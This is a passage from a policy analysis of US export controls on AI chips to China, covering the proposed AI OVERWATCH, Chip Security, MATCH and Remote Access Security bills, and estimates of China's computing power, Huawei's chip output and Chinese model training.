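| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | Prohibited |
| A new chip as fast as the A100, first marketed in 2027 | 4,992 | Prohibited |

Oddly, as the last row shows, the date condition would bar a new chip only as fast as Nvidia's 2020 flagship from China, even though the H200, which is more than three times as fast, could go there. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below earlier limits, and the condition prevents it from doing the same with a new chip whose TPP is just below 21,000. A new chip modelled on the H20 would still be eligible for a licence.

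The April text would also cancel all existing licences for these chips. BIS would then have to refuse every new application within one business day. These refusals would continue until two weeks after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The strategy must determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones, the central question in Huang's argument for selling there. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly if it wanted to resume H200 sales, or delay it to keep the refusals in place.

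### What Congress could do with 30 days' notice

The bill would require BIS to send two committees each licence application for a lower-tier chip and the proposed licence, including the quantity, the buyer and the conditions, at least 30 days before approving it. By contrast, the public learned in 2026 of the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba six months after BIS had granted many of them.

Under the House version, Congress could block a licence only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Trump vetoed three joint resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*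 therefore overstates the power when it describes the House version as giving Congress a veto. The April text has no special procedure for blocking a licence.

The certifications may restrict sales more than the threat of a vote would. BIS would have to certify that the government had no information that the buyer had ever supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. It is hard to see how BIS could certify this for Tencent while the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would reduce neither the American lead in total installed computing power nor the supply of chips and high-speed memory to American buyers.

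The April bill would also let companies that BIS designated as "trusted United States persons" send their own chips to data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries without a licence. These companies would have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, much as the worldwide rule of January 2025 required of American companies with universal status. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of such a company.

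### Permanent, or 18 months?

Accounts differ on how long the ban on the fastest chips would last. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got a version of the bill into a proposed package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a press report reposted on his website, said this version shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. His announcement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), said the bill would extend Trump's existing policy "for 18 months". But Lau and colleagues reported that an updated version circulated in November would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. On December 3, Eastland described the aim as a ban of "at least 18 months".

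The April text suggests how all of these could be accurate. Its ban has no end date, but BIS could change the thresholds that define a banned chip starting 24 months after the strategy reached Congress. A majority of the agencies on the Operating Committee, which settles licence disputes, would first have to agree, and the change could not harm national security. If the later version replaced 24 months with 18, the ban would be permanent unless officials acted, but they could start to loosen it after 18 months. This is an inference from the April text. As of December 3, negotiators had not released the final wording, which must also specify when the 18 months begin.

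### Tracking the chips and restricting the tools

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia already has its own tracking requirement, but it covers only neoclouds outside the United States. The act would cover exports generally and would apply even if Nvidia dropped its requirement. Eastland describes the mechanism as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring that relies on counting servers in a warehouse could fail to detect replicas like the ones prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

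The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China is less effective if Chinese factories can make good substitutes, which requires equipment from the Dutch company ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and a few others. The bill gives American officials a period to negotiate with allied governments, after which the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. An earlier version would also have barred ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the negotiated version would allow this with American permission.

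### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power could be challenged in court, because the Export Control Reform Act covers transfers of items and a customer who rents computing power remotely receives no chip. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give Commerce clear authority to require licences for remote access if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

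The defence package may overlap with the Remote Access Security Act. The White House added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act aimed at Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The same article cites a report in The Information that Nvidia had been among the strongest lobbyists against such limits. Accounts of the final package do not list the Remote Access Security Act separately, so Commerce may get a specific prohibition rather than that act's general licensing power.

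### How far the package had got

The chip measures reached the final negotiations without a vote of the full Senate. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to MeriTalk. Democrats blocked debate in July because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, and BillTrack50 records that on July 23 the Senate withdrew the motion to take up the bill. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but that version had no comparable limits on chips.

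The scandal over Huang's relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive gave the measures new momentum in November. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. All three bills were then in the package with few changes, and the text was due within days.

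Neither chamber had yet voted on the package. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that twelve senators wanted to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel. Warren, who supports all three chip bills, was one of them. If the package fails before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, the chip bills will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, though Democrats will then control both chambers.

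Trump had not endorsed the bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the war.

### The case for a law

Supporters want limits that a president cannot trade away. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in talks with China. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senators Chuck Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim publicly pressed him on export controls because they feared another trade, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would change little as long as he keeps to that. It would matter if he or a later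 president were willing to change the policy to get something from Beijing.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tougher controls, argues that Congress should oversee transfers of AI chips, as it has done for other sensitive technology for decades. It quotes Lin Junyang, then one of Alibaba's AI leads, as acknowledging that the American advantage in computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude".

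Testimony to lawmakers on December 2 by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave supporters another argument. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports a House committee's summary of it. In early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Nvidia the proposed conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, and Teter presented their position to American agencies. It is normal for officials to ask an exporter whether conditions are workable, but less normal for the buyers those conditions are supposed to restrain to comment on a draft that Congress has not seen. Nobody has established whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

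A law would not fully constrain a president. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and in 2025 Trump repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce the ban while he negotiated with China. A company that relied on a similar promise not to enforce the law when shipping Blackwell chips would take a much larger risk than under the current rules, since a later administration could prosecute it.

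### The case against

The technical limits may be the weakest part of the AI OVERWATCH Act. BIS had to replace its first thresholds after a year, and chips have become much faster since then. The April text would fix the definitions as they stood on January 1, 2026, and keep the thresholds unchanged for at least two years. The freeze would mainly prevent officials from loosening the rules, because BIS could still use its existing powers to restrict chips that the act missed. Flagship chips had a TPP of about 4,800 in 2020, but by 2028 chips at that level may pose little danger.

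In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, calls for a "clean" defence bill that protects American technology without harming the AI chip industry. Earlier export controls did such harm to the American satellite industry. In 1998, after a scandal over American companies' help to China's rocket programme, Congress put commercial satellites under the much stricter export controls for weapons. American manufacturers lost sales to European rivals, some of which advertised satellites free of American parts. Congress did not let the president reverse the policy for most satellites until the defence bill for fiscal 2013.

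The satellite controls show how hard it is to undo a law made in the middle of a scandal. But they also applied to sales to allies, who could buy from Europe instead. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban covers a few hostile countries, and nobody outside the United States sells them chips as good as Nvidia's. The ban would also cost Nvidia little at first, since it had already stopped shipping H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue there. ASML has more to lose, because it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

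Huang's main objection is that, in the longer term, shutting Nvidia out would give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips, a point he repeated to House members on December 1. The Business Times considers this the strongest argument against the bills and says it still holds despite his personal troubles. The MATCH Act is the best answer to it, because a protected market helps Huawei much less if Chinese factories cannot get the machines they need to supply it. The Act's effect depends on the Netherlands and Japan cooperating, or on the United States forcing their companies to comply.

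Beijing objects to all three bills. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called on the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He argued that businesses' choices had created global supply chains and that disrupting them served nobody's interest. China's record weakens that complaint, since its officials told companies in 2025 to avoid the H20 and cancel orders for another Nvidia chip. Opponents in the United States make a better argument, that a president who cannot relax the limits has nothing to offer China in return for rare earths or anything else. Supporters intend the bills to impose that constraint.

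## What the controls have done to computing power in China

The controls can succeed at one aim and fail at another, although supporters of the bills in Congress assume that they work. Since 2022 officials have wanted to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, slow China's frontier AI, preserve the American lead, and stop China from making good substitutes for the chips it can't buy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about AI, and that chips matter only because advanced models need so much computing power. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, yet its developers still release good models, and an army may need only a few thousand chips.

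### Counting the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public breakdown, estimated in April 2026 that China had the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. It converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Source of computing power | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Estimated sales of each Nvidia and AMD chip |
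| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Reported shipments of each company |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The rental figure is the least certain. It combines known and suspected clusters, mostly in Southeast Asia, with a multiplier for undiscovered ones. A second ChinaTalk analysis instead estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also reached 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the second called his method less precise and warned that both estimates could be wrong and match by coincidence.

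Later estimates are higher. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress put the total for 2026 at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027. Rented chips account for 1.8 million of the forecast 4.2 million increase, but the forecast predates the November rule on renting. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that China rented about a fifth of its computing power. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third, roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese ones.

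China's official figure for its computing power was 2,592 exaflops (quintillions of operations per second) at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret without a bit length. It equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, and half that if it refers to 8-bit operations. The higher number is consistent with ChinaTalk's range but well below the 3.6 million left after subtracting rented chips from the institute's total.

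All of these totals are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s and that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to trace where chips ended up, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

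H100 equivalents understate how well China can run trained models. ChinaTalk counts almost 1.5 million H20s, which come to 224,000 H100 equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, which often matters more when a model is answering users, they equal about 1.8 million H100s. The measure also overstates how well Chinese chips perform. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about 77% of an H100's speed, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

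### Memory, the scarcest part

Even a fast processor sits idle while it waits for data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

In December 2024 BIS added HBM to the control list as 3A090.c. The entry covers stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every type in production at the time exceeded. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to South Korean factories that use American tools. Chinese firms anticipated the control, and Epoch AI estimates that they had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before it took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

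China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's model uses a forecast that CXMT's monthly output of HBM wafers will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei also has to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers.

The control on memory applies differently to memory inside a finished chip. McGuire points out that the H200, which BIS now licenses for China, contains a type of HBM that an exporter could not sell there separately.

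### The dies from Taiwan

Each AI chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so TSMC should not have made dies for it without a licence. According to McGuire, TSMC nevertheless made nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024.

ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which use two, for a total of about 1.9 million dies. TSMC's dies could have supplied all of these chips, even if a third had been defective. McGuire suspects that most or all of the chips came from Taiwan, and a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C. Much of the apparent rise of a Chinese rival was therefore due to a failure to enforce the controls.

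BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule. Until then, a factory could largely rely on what its customer told it about a chip's purpose. Now it has to presume that any processor it makes with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion. A shell company would find it harder to mislead the factory about the number of transistors than about its customers, because the factory makes the chip.

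Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Still, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could get all the dies it needed from less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity, so memory is the tighter limit for now.

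### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei still depends on foreign parts for these chips, including their memory.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled South Korean HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
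| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power, or about 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate for Huawei from the Institute for Progress, roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100 equivalents. The two estimates differ by a factor of up to four, but this barely changes the size of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

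The Commerce Department was further off, estimating at most 200,000 Huawei chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure. McGuire had deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000 and found that Huawei would still reach only about 5% of Nvidia's output, so his conclusion still holds. But the department's error is a reason to distrust confident official statements about what Huawei cannot do.

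Chip for chip, the Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

TPP = 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

The 950DT's score is half the H100's and less than a sixth of the B300's, which is 54,000. Its memory speed of 4 terabytes per second is half that of Nvidia's B300 and slightly better than the H100's, so the 950DT competes better at running models than at training them. Huawei compensates for the chips' lower performance by connecting many of them. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 Ascends this year, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. Signals between distant chips in the Huawei system share crowded links, so the system's real performance depends heavily on the software and the type of work.

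The results so far are modest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even in an optimistic case, with Chinese HBM production 18 times larger by the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. But 12 million is several times what China has today, so China could have enough of its own chips for many uses while falling further behind in total computing power.

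Such forecasts can quickly become outdated. Huawei originally planned to release its next chip, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. ServerNews reports that the company now promises one version in the first quarter of that year, nine months early.

### What DeepSeek V3 did and did not show

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones on many tests, and reported training it on 2,048 H800 chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

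A standard approximation for the arithmetic in training is six operations for each active parameter and each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the worldwide rule would have controlled model weights. V3 showed that a skilled team could train a very good model with much less computing power than officials had treated as dangerous.

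DeepSeek's V3 model is weak evidence about the controls in force when it came out. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally in China until October 2023 and which matched the H100's processing speed. V3 is therefore evidence against the 2022 bandwidth test, which BIS had already abandoned. DeepSeek made clear that its $5.6 million training cost excluded earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

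DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, according to press reports summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025). The engineers had more success running models on the chips.

### The chips behind the models of 2026

By 2026 at least one large Chinese model had reportedly been trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Meituan, a delivery company, said it used more than 50,000 domestic chips for LongCat 2.0. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found this account feasible. The model activates about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which required about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer Ascends and suggests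 something like the 910B. At plausible efficiency, 50,000 of those chips would finish the training in about 33 days. However, LongCat's benchmark results are around the level of smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

It is less clear which chips trained DeepSeek V4, released as a preview in April 2026. Reuters reported that some of the training was done on Huawei chips. That could include the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or only the later refinement, much of which consists of running the model and scoring its answers. DeepSeek reportedly has 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham calculates that they could serve most of its current users and handle much of the refinement, but sees no proof that the first stage ran on them.

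Other developers seem to prefer Nvidia whenever they can get it. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, analysed Chinese models and concluded that six leading ones from four developers show traces of Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the developers must have rented or smuggled them. The traces are circumstantial evidence, and they can't show where the chips were. Renting is plausible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those B200s have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s.

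Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is probably the strongest evidence that Chinese developers can stay close to the frontier. Moonshot has been accused of training it partly on restricted American chips in Thailand, an accusation China's embassy called entirely unfounded. K3 also uses computation very efficiently, activating only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train such a model, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically do it in about five.

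### How far behind, and why

The Institute for Progress estimates that the American lead in model capability is about 6.5 months. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the institute calculated that a roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power for training should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the difference to distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a better one. If that is right, chip controls alone can't extend the lead much, because Chinese developers make up half of the expected lead through ordinary access to American models.

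The gap between Chinese and American models varies by measure. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best Chinese model trailed by only 2.7% in March 2026. But a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks, which most concern security officials. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States would keep a large advantage in computing power. The United States did keep that advantage, but its models also stayed ahead.

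DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently thinks the gap is larger. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that minutes of an investor meeting record him saying DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind, with computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He reportedly attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing resources. Neither he nor the company has confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that his frustration over the viral posts contributed to the suspension of a second funding round, which makes it less likely that the minutes were completely fabricated.

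Liang put only part of the blame on the export controls. He said DeepSeek would not have enough money to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. In a circulated transcript that The Low Down translated, he also said that collecting high-quality training data takes time, and that neither money nor chips determines how long.

Other companies report shortages more openly. DeepSeek named computing power as a constraint in its technical paper on V3.2, and Moonshot paused new subscriptions when it neared the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is the main dissenter. In November 2025 he predicted a surplus of computing power, Caixin Global (2025) reports. Huawei's customers are better placed to judge, because they have to find the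 chips.

### Could China have replaced what it lost?

McGuire gives the main argument for the controls, that they cost China computing power it cannot make for itself. Testing it means guessing what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. A fifth of the computing power Nvidia is shipping in 2026 would be:

23 million × 20% = 4.6 million H100 equivalents

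In a single year, that would match the Institute for Progress's estimate of the whole Chinese total. That amount is probably too high, though. It would mean about 1.2 million chips, costing $47 billion at $40,000 each. Goldman Sachs projected that China's four largest internet companies would spend about $102 billion on all their infrastructure in 2026, against $764 billion for their five American counterparts. McGuire argues that Chinese spending is low mainly because there are few chips to buy. But Chinese AI companies also earn much less than American ones, so some of the gap would exist anyway. Beijing might also have restricted purchases, as it did with the H20.

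Chinese companies' attempts to buy foreign chips are better evidence. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD applied to sell them 3.4 million chips. Even if all had been H200s, the slower model on offer, they would have provided more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates China had in total. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved would roughly equal Huawei's output for 2026, although Nvidia had delivered only a small part of its share when it stopped shipping. Companies would not order on that scale, or pay smugglers, if domestic chips met their needs.

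The controls also affect the US lead over China by changing how much computing power the United States itself has. TSMC's capacity is limited, and the same production lines yield more computing power when they make newer chips. The Institute for Progress therefore argues that for every H200 exported to China, the United States loses more computing power than China gains. This holds only while chip manufacturing capacity, rather than electricity, limits computing power.

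The November 2026 rule may provide a clearer test than anything so far of whether limited computing power holds Chinese developers back. ChinaTalk estimates that cutting off their rented chips would add about six months to the American lead in computing power, if BIS enforces the rule. If the developers lost those chips and kept releasing models at the same pace, it would be hard to keep arguing that computing power is what holds them back.

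### Did the controls help Huawei?

Critics answer that the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Tech Policy Press argues that uncertainty about American supply pushed Chinese companies towards domestic alternatives, and that Huawei benefited most because it no longer faced foreign competition. This argument has some merit, because a Chinese developer with a reliable supply of H100s would have had little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Each developer that makes the switch helps Huawei find and fix faults in Huawei's own software.

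But China wanted its own chips well before 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan dates from 2015, and Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018. Without controls, Huawei would also have kept its access to TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, which supplied parts for its best chip of 2025. It would have had more competition at home and much better products. A stronger version of the criticism is that the United States should restrict chipmaking tools but sell China the chips. That policy would deny Huawei both the factories and the protected market. The policy's weakness is that Beijing can protect Huawei's market itself, as it started to do in 2025.

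*Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, economists at the European Commission's research centre, compares monthly trade in controlled and uncontrolled products from 2017 to August 2024. It finds that the controls cut American chip exports to China by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year, with the largest increase in the European Union. This suggests that China reacted by buying machines from ASML and others while it could, and that the controls partly encouraged the investment they were meant to prevent.

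The trade data are limited because customs codes do not separate an H100 from an ordinary chip, and most of Nvidia's AI chips ship from Asia. The study also ends before the memory and foundry rules. Even with more machines, SMIC does not so far have a process as good as TSMC's. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the restrictions on tools significantly slowed China's chipmaking, and that the chip restrictions did not prevent China from developing competitive models but may make them harder to deploy at scale. The chip restrictions also left Chinese cloud companies with almost no AI data centres of their own abroad.

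In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied software projects related to language models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

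This is consistent with the idea that scarcity forced Chinese developers to be efficient, but it doesn't prove it. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the October 2022 rule and would have set off a burst of Chinese interest in language models even without the controls. Jin and colleagues describe only an association. Efficiency is also a poor substitute for chips in the long run, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and an American company can adopt them and run them on ten times as many chips.

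The evidence better supports the claim that the controls reduced China's computing power than the claim that they backfired. Chinese chips replaced only part of what the controls kept out, and TSMC made many of those chips. The controls have done much less to hold back individual models, which depend more on good engineering, rented chips and distillation.

### What American companies lost

Nvidia's clearest losses came from the H20. It took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 and lost about $8 billion in sales that it had expected the next quarter. The potential losses are larger. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, H200 sales to China made up 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $109 billion. If China had kept a 20% share, sales there would have been worth about $22 billion.

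Nvidia can offset lost sales in China as long as customers elsewhere are waiting for chips. Even in the quarter when H20 sales fell by $4 billion, its revenue from data-centre chips was 50% higher than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Losing the Chinese market would matter more if demand weakened, and by then Huawei would have had years to establish itself there.

Studies disagree about the wider damage. Bonnet and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found lower profits, market value and employment at American firms whose Chinese customers came under controls. They also cite one that found less innovation at American suppliers and more at the Chinese companies those suppliers could no longer serve. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of 30 firms that found no harm to innovation. The studies that found harm looked at controls on named customers,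 so they may be a poor guide to the effect on Nvidia, which could sell several times as many chips as it has.

### Military use

The evidence is weakest on whether the controls have achieved the aim officials cite most often, which is to limit China's military capabilities. The Chinese military does not publish which chips it uses. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Their attempts show demand, but not what they obtained or whether it improved any weapons.

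A military laboratory with 10,000 H100s would have a powerful cluster by the standards of weapons research, but it would need less than 0.4% of China's computing power as estimated by ChinaTalk. The government can give the armed forces priority, so a national shortage will affect internet companies long before it affects the military. The armed forces can also adopt commercial models, so the controls can limit military use indirectly if they make the best of those models weaker or too expensive to run in large numbers. This indirect military benefit can't be larger than the controls' effect on Chinese AI in general, which the Institute for Progress currently puts at a few months.
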